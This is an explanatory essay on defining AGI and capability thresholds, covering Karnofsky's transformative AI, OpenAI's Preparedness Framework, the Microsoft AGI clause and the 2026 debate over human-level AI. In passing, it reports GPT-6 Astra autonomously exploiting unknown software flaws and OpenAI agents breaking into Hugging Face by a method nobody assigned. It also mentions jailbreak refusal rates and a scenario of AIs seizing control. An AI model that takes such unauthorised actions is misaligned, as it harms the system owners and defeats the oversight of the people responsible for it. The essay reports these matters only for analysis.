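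OpenAI's o3, the model that prompted the essay, supports the essay's argument. The economist Tyler Cowen considered o3 AGI, but OpenAI had determined that it did not reach even the lower danger level in any of the three areas the company tracks, so calling it AGI gave no reason to add safeguards.

They are less convincing when they extend this to every threshold, as in the essay's subtitle, "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They concede that AI might be able to improve itself without limit, that this could cause some sudden changes, and that early warning systems are therefore important, but such systems need a threshold. They are more convincing when they argue that definitions of AGI don't provide one, since a system could meet a definition while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

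### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't compare AI with humans, so a transformative AI might lack many human abilities. For example, it might only read scientific papers, suggest hypotheses and design experiments, but do this well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

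This definition aims directly at what people care about, but it is hard to apply in advance. It also left a great deal to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version. AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
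- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a weapon or a means of surveillance.

The first two conditions again use human scientists and workers as the standard. They are still clearer than most definitions of AGI, because the second specifies the cost and fixes the list of tasks at a particular date, so jobs invented later don't change the threshold. Only the third requires no comparison with humans, but no one can apply it until the transition happens.

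Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky devised the term, found that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because so many writers were already describing AI as part of a "fourth industrial revolution".

### Danger levels

AI companies need thresholds they can apply before a system has changed the world. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them by the harm a model could make possible. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

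| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
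| AI self-improvement | is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The novice and the expert in the first two rows are people the model might help, not a standard for it to match. The test is how much more they can do with it. A model could reach these levels without being able to plan a week's errands.

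### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation, its first.

OpenAI based its decision on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It took control of the computer when the browser opened a web file, and it turned an ordinary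 user account on the operating system into one with full control.

This is good evidence that Astra can do such work without help. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described full attacks on only a few pieces of software. The framework sets no number for "many", so whether Astra met the threshold was a matter of judgement. Caution made sense, since a model that can break into a leading browser can probably break into weaker programs too.

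Because of the designation, OpenAI planned to release Astra but give only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities at first. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but OpenAI reports that about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. A threshold that applies to one model may therefore mostly shift work to others rather than slow research overall.

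### Where the human standard returns

The self-improvement levels differ from the other two because they use human researchers as the standard. A "mid-career research engineer" is a reference human, and "superhuman" sets the bar above every human researcher. The other Critical condition measures speed, but relative to the pace of 2024, when people did most of the work. In OpenAI's example, a generation of progress would take four weeks instead of about twenty.

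*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold increase in research speed, is too high, and notes that Anthropic's is a doubling. In November 2026, METR estimated that development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as before. If that pace lasts, it would be close to Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's.

The critique also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generation of progress or "several months", which is how long the speed has to last. It proposes halting development when a model's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold is easier to check, but it also depends on human performance, because a time horizon is a length of human working time. On METR's trend in late 2026, models would reach the threshold in about eleven months.

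OpenAI describes its research goals even more explicitly in human terms. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in October 2025 that an "intern-level" research assistant was plausible by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

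The word "intern" suggests a beginner, but the definition measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled researcher. It also doesn't specify a required success rate. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns often need help too, but the definition doesn't limit how much help the AI can receive.

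OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still chose the research priorities. Fortune (2026) describes the planned automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, so it would differ from these agents in the kind of work it does as well as the length of its tasks.

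Human standards probably return here because the job is a human one. A safety team can describe a working cyberattack by what it does to a computer, but good research is much harder to describe without referring to the people who do it. The same is true of PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that can automate scientific and technological progress. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* recommends PASTA as a replacement, though one reader of that post wondered whether the bar was too high.

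### The case for keeping a line

Most people have some idea of what "human level" means, which is an advantage of the term. One commenter on the forum post agreed with most of it but argued that people need a shorthand, and that "human-level AI" is familiar and fairly easy to grasp. Toner accepts that AGI was a helpful term when every existing system was narrow. She objects that it now lets people believe they agree when one means o3 with a search tool and another means an AI that could run a civilisation. A shorthand is risky in a contract but does little harm in a conversation, where someone can ask what it means.

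OpenAI and Microsoft wrote an AGI threshold into a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a commercial dispute. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies had since agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. An accountant could come close to checking that, but it has little to do with human ability, because a system that only placed advertisements could meet it.

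Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). This made sense because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would end once AGI was declared, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early. An independent panel can make the verdict impartial, but it still needs a definition of AGI to apply, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts were supposed to decide.

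The companies announced in February 2026 that the definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they published new terms, which Microsoft (2026) summarised without mentioning AGI.

| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models made after AGI | through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | until AGI | ended |
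| OpenAI's share of revenue paid to Microsoft | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a cap |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The companies still needed a cutoff, but they used a date instead of AGI.

Forecasters cannot make the same substitution, because the date is what they are trying to predict. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests forecasting a different event, the arrival of a self-sufficient population of AIs that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to use robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz and manufacture chips. Forecasting this event helps in estimating the risk that AI kills everyone, because AIs that did so before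 they were self-sufficient would soon stop running. AIs could still be dangerous before then, since they could seize control while relying on people for physical work. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population was more likely than not to exist within ten years, and expected many people who believed AGI had already arrived to find that forecast absolutely crazy.

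## The dispute over whether AI has reached the human level

In February 2026, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that AI had already reached the human level. Eddy Keming Chen (a philosopher), Mikhail Belkin (a computer scientist), Leon Bergen (a linguist) and David Danks (who works on data science, philosophy and policy) called their comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. However, Fortune (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said large language models were not a path to it.

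Hassabis and the four academics were judging roughly the same models, so their disagreement probably comes largely from what they require of a machine.

### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which readers quote in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. They refine this to "sufficient breadth and depth" of cognitive abilities. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. They set no score for "sufficient" and rely instead on clear cases, namely humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however good they are at sums.

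Johnson writes in an article for the University of California that the four think a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every field, working like a human mind or surpassing people. They also don't require it to be fast, efficient or profitable.

Their evidence comes in three tiers. The first, which they call Turing-test level, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is superhuman performance, which means making revolutionary scientific discoveries. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third for human-level intelligence because so few people reach it.

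This is a strong reply to anyone who demands more of machines than of people, since most people would fail the second tier. But the same evidence supports fewer conclusions about a machine. Human abilities tend to go together, so someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, whereas GPT-5 could not, despite being excellent at mathematics.

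The two definitions also differ, because a system that does 70 out of 100 cognitive tasks very well has plenty of breadth and depth but falls short of doing almost all of them. The evidence fits the definition based on breadth and depth much better than the one that requires almost all tasks.

In another philosophers' discussion, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader objected that language models have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The reader proposed comparing them with a human on the same energy and space. Otherwise, the reader wrote, it is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is a fair complaint about efficiency, but Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude efficiency from their standard.

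### Bodies, goals and mistakes

Some critics hold that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this view an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for interacting almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

On Daily Nous, Daniel Story replied that the paper's starting definition is anthropocentric because it refers to tasks humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien fails at it. A possible answer is that movement is not cognitive, but then the result depends on which tasks the definition excludes.

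Will Conner offered a better argument that general intelligence needs a body. It has to adapt to feedback from its surroundings, and the body that provides the feedback need not be human. He added that Hawking had a body all his life. But a program can get feedback without a body, as GPT-6 Astra does when it works out the rules of a game by trying moves. Conner's argument therefore supports testing whether a system adapts, which can be done with or without a robot.

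Chen and colleagues concede that current models do not form independent goals and usually act only when a user asks. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers when people consulted it. Conner found their discussion of autonomy much too brief, because it is at least plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations.

A contributor to Leiter Reports argued that in a truly open-ended situation, nobody has specified the task, so someone has to decide what is worth doing. If the user always decides, part of the general intelligence belongs to the user. Another contributor replied that leaving this decision to the user is probably a commercial choice, not a limit of the technology. Companies want predictable products, and researchers have already studied agents that develop their own goals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face,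 they chose a method nobody had given them, but their goal came from the test.

Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that models make things up by pointing out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. Elisa Freschi objected that models make kinds of mistakes that people do not. Another reader of Daily Nous noted that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge is thin, and expected the professor's errors to fall there. The reader considered a model's errors completely unpredictable. A tester could check this by asking people and models how sure they are of each answer.

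*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in *Nature*, describes a similar comparison. People and language models judged the reliability of the same news sources and often classified them the same way. When the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

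The three critics offer this example as proof that similar behaviour can come from different processes. But withholding judgement is itself behaviour, and a test that scored confidence would detect the difference. The example is therefore a poor argument against judging by behaviour, though it is a good argument for better tests.

One reply to the objection that models need vastly more data than children is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but if both players take up an unfamiliar game, the fast learner will probably do better, and being able to learn unfamiliar things is a large part of what people mean by "general".

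None of the four authors answered under their own names on Daily Nous. But when a reader asked whether anyone thinks calculators are intelligent, someone posting as "The original commentary" replied by quoting the statement that they are not.

### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the definition itself. He imagined a huge look-up table that lists a good reply to everything anyone could type. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

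Such a table could not exist, because a keyboard with 30 symbols allows 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible exchanges of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but rightly replies that the example only has to show that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. However, Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence that accumulates, not as a guarantee, and an impossible machine does little to weaken evidence about real ones. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

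Maudlin's better argument is that people infer that others are intelligent partly because they know others work much as they do. He compares this to recognising fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that skilled people have been filling the shelves with imitations. When a reader asked whether any performance could persuade him that a system that works very differently from a person was intelligent, Maudlin said that output alone could not.

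In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that nobody can yet fully explain human thought, but engineers know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to suppose they are intelligent. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

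Requiring that a machine's builders not know how it works seems to be the wrong test, because a machine that outperformed every scientist would still fail if they did. Knowing that a model predicts text also leaves much unexplained, including why it solves one problem and fails at the next. Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

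In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the behavioural argument circular because engineers design language models to produce the signs of thought that the tests look for. This is a serious problem for tests that reward sounding human, but much less so for programming, since a program either runs or does not, as Salvaggio himself notes.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. They argue that the term originally implied flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar environments, which success on benchmarks does not establish. They cite modest economic effects as further evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Such figures depend on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do, so they are weak evidence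 about intelligence. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that a machine either has an ability at the human level or lacks it entirely. On that assumption, one failed logic puzzle shows that a model cannot reason. The paper argues that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people too. This weakens many quick dismissals of AI, but it makes a plain yes to the question in *Nature* less informative. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) criticises both those who treat broad competence as evidence of agency or human-like understanding and those who treat text prediction as proof that a model understands nothing.

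### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, and they set aside the view that nobody does as too remote from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, writing on Daily Nous, thought this was the important step in their argument.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author reject the assumption that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at a limited range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people think their intelligence is general because they cannot see the abilities they lack. Magnus Carlsen is superb at chess by human standards, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily, so they conclude that humans as a species are bad at chess.

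Hassabis had already disputed LeCun's view in December 2025, with support from Elon Musk. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

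Both claims can be true, since one is about an idealised brain and the other about an actual person. Neither affects whether a machine can match a human. If humans are specialists, a machine that matches them at everything they do is still human-equivalent, even if it shouldn't be called "general".

In place of AGI, the paper proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they cannot. It does not have to start with all these skills, and the paper measures progress by how quickly a system learns new ones.

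Measuring speed of learning improves on a fixed list of skills, because new tasks keep appearing and nobody can test them all. It also fits the example of the two chess masters, where speed of learning distinguishes players of equal skill. But speed of learning means little without a definition of what counts as having learned. A program might learn the legal moves of chess in a minute and need a week to beat a champion. For human tasks, the definition requires exceeding humans, so it still depends on a human standard. The paper doesn't specify whether exceeding humans means beating the median player, the champion or a team.

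The measure also needs a rule for combining results across tasks. Suppose one system learns its first task in 1 day and its second in 100, while another takes 15 days for each. The second is faster by the ordinary average (15 days against 50.5), but the first is faster by the geometric mean (10 against 15). The definition itself is stricter than either average, because the system must be able to exceed humans at any human task, so a single task it could never learn would disqualify it.

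There is no human score to beat on tasks that humans cannot do, so testers would need another standard for success. They would also have to decide which of these tasks are useful. The paper leaves "utility" undefined, though it mentions economic value and social agreement as candidates. It rejects OpenAI's definition partly because assessing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but "any task humans can do" has the same problem. Testers could reasonably sample new tasks under either definition.

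The paper argues more broadly that specialised systems will win. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem. It also cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and says that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. But the theorem covers all possible problems, and the ones people care about have a lot in common. The paper also allows for a system that sends each request to a specialised part of itself, and a user might see little difference between such a system and a general one.

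### The case against AGI as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a better "north star". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, including Salvaggio, doubt that the field needs a single guiding goal. They presented their case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the year before the *Nature* comment.

Their first reason is that the term "AGI" makes people think they agree. Researchers, companies and journalists all use it as if it had one meaning, so they never discuss which goals are worth pursuing. The vagueness also leads to bad science, because a researcher who has not said exactly what a system should do cannot say what would count as failure. For example, they criticise the claim that a model's ability to link objects to a wider visual context showed "imagination".

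They argue that choosing a goal is a political and ethical matter as well as a technical one. A definition based on economic value, for instance, favours some kinds of work over others. Talk of generality lets researchers postpone these choices and excludes people who should have a say, including experts in other fields and those the technology will affect. Funding and fashion can also push a field towards a poor goal. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind current AI, for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules.

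The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals and involving more people in choosing them. In response to the argument that better definitions of AGI would solve these problems, it concedes that some might help. But it predicts that the words "intelligence" and "general" will keep attracting hype however carefully researchers define them, and that a single unifying vision will crowd out other goals.

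The events of 2026 support the paper's first reason, since people applied the term AGI to the same models and reached opposite verdicts. The paper is less convincing when it blames AGI for problems that would exist without it. Companies would still chase high benchmark scores and own most of the computing power if nobody had ever used the term. The paper shows that talk of AGI could make these problems worse, but does not measure by how much. If the field insists on an overarching goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI.

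A bad goal can still be reached, so none of this shows that Chen and colleagues were wrong about existing models.

### GPT-6 Astra

The dispute intensified again on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials.

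OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous and able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra made progress on autonomy. On a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6 per cent in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 per cent in 75 minutes. Whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work is harder to judge. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI had reported no result for it on GDPval, and the Artificial Analysis ratings compare it only with other models.

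Much of the excitement was about ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. It took an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people did, which is some evidence of the quick learning that Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. But ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed (everything that matters is inside the game) and deterministic (the same move in the same position always has the same result). A manager's work is neither, since a supplier can go bankrupt halfway through a project.

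Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the score was not proof of AGI but called the model impressive. He was especially pleased that Astra built symbolic models of the games, with explicit notes on the position of each part and what each control did. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

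Later results fit that expectation, including METR's on tasks that are hard to check and Epoch's on work done by its own staff. Neither shows how Astra compares with people across most paid work, which is what OpenAI's definition requires.

### What test results could settle

The parties differ on all four choices in a claim of human-equivalence.

| Party | Which humans | Which abilities | Under what conditions | Combined how | Verdict |
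|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | individual people | many mental abilities, but not movement or choosing goals | a user asks; efficiency ignored | enough breadth and depth, with no exact line | reached |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | not stated | flexible, reliable and self-directed competence | unfamiliar situations, little human help | each is essential | not reached |
| Maudlin | humans as the model of how intelligence works | producing answers in a similar way | a system's origin counts as evidence | not stated | not reached |
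| OpenAI's charter | people who do the work | economically valuable work | high autonomy | most of the work | Brockman: perhaps, with Astra |
| ARC Prize | the median person who finished a level | learning new games | closed, deterministic games | one score for all games | AGI not shown |
| Marcus, on Astra | not stated | open-ended real-world tasks | robust performance | not stated | AGI not shown |
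| Goldfeder and colleagues | not stated | learning any human task and useful others | speed of learning | every human task | AGI is the wrong target |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | depends on the goal | depends on the goal | depends on the goal | no overall verdict | AGI is the wrong goal |

Part of the dispute is about what current systems can do, and better tests could settle that part. The rest would continue even if everyone accepted every test result.

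| Question | Could agreed test results settle it? |
|---|---|
| Are models reliable in unfamiliar situations? | yes |
| Do models know when they are likely to be wrong? | yes |
| Does Astra outperform people at most paid work? | yes, once someone defines "most" |
| Does general intelligence require a body or goals of one's own? | no |
| Does it matter how a system produces its answers? | no |
| Should humans set the standard? | no |
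| Should researchers aim for AGI? | no |

A dispute about what AI can do can become a dispute about what counts as intelligence. Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, says legal scholars have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that judges sometimes have political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions never learns them. One reader replied that the finding shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, whereas Leiter thinks it makes the models less intelligent than people who understand what courts do. If everyone accepts the finding, more test cases would not help the two agree.

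*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores are not evidence that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks do not cover all of them. A broader benchmark could answer that objection. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that AGI is impossible because building it would require modeling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. It also disputes the benchmark evidence, but better benchmarks would answer only that part of its case.

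The factual disagreements can narrow quickly. In their reply to the *Nature* comment, Marcus and his co-authors described language models as brittle and heavily dependent on human help. By September, Marcus was praising Astra for building the kind of model of its surroundings that he had long said AI needed, and asking how far that ability extended.
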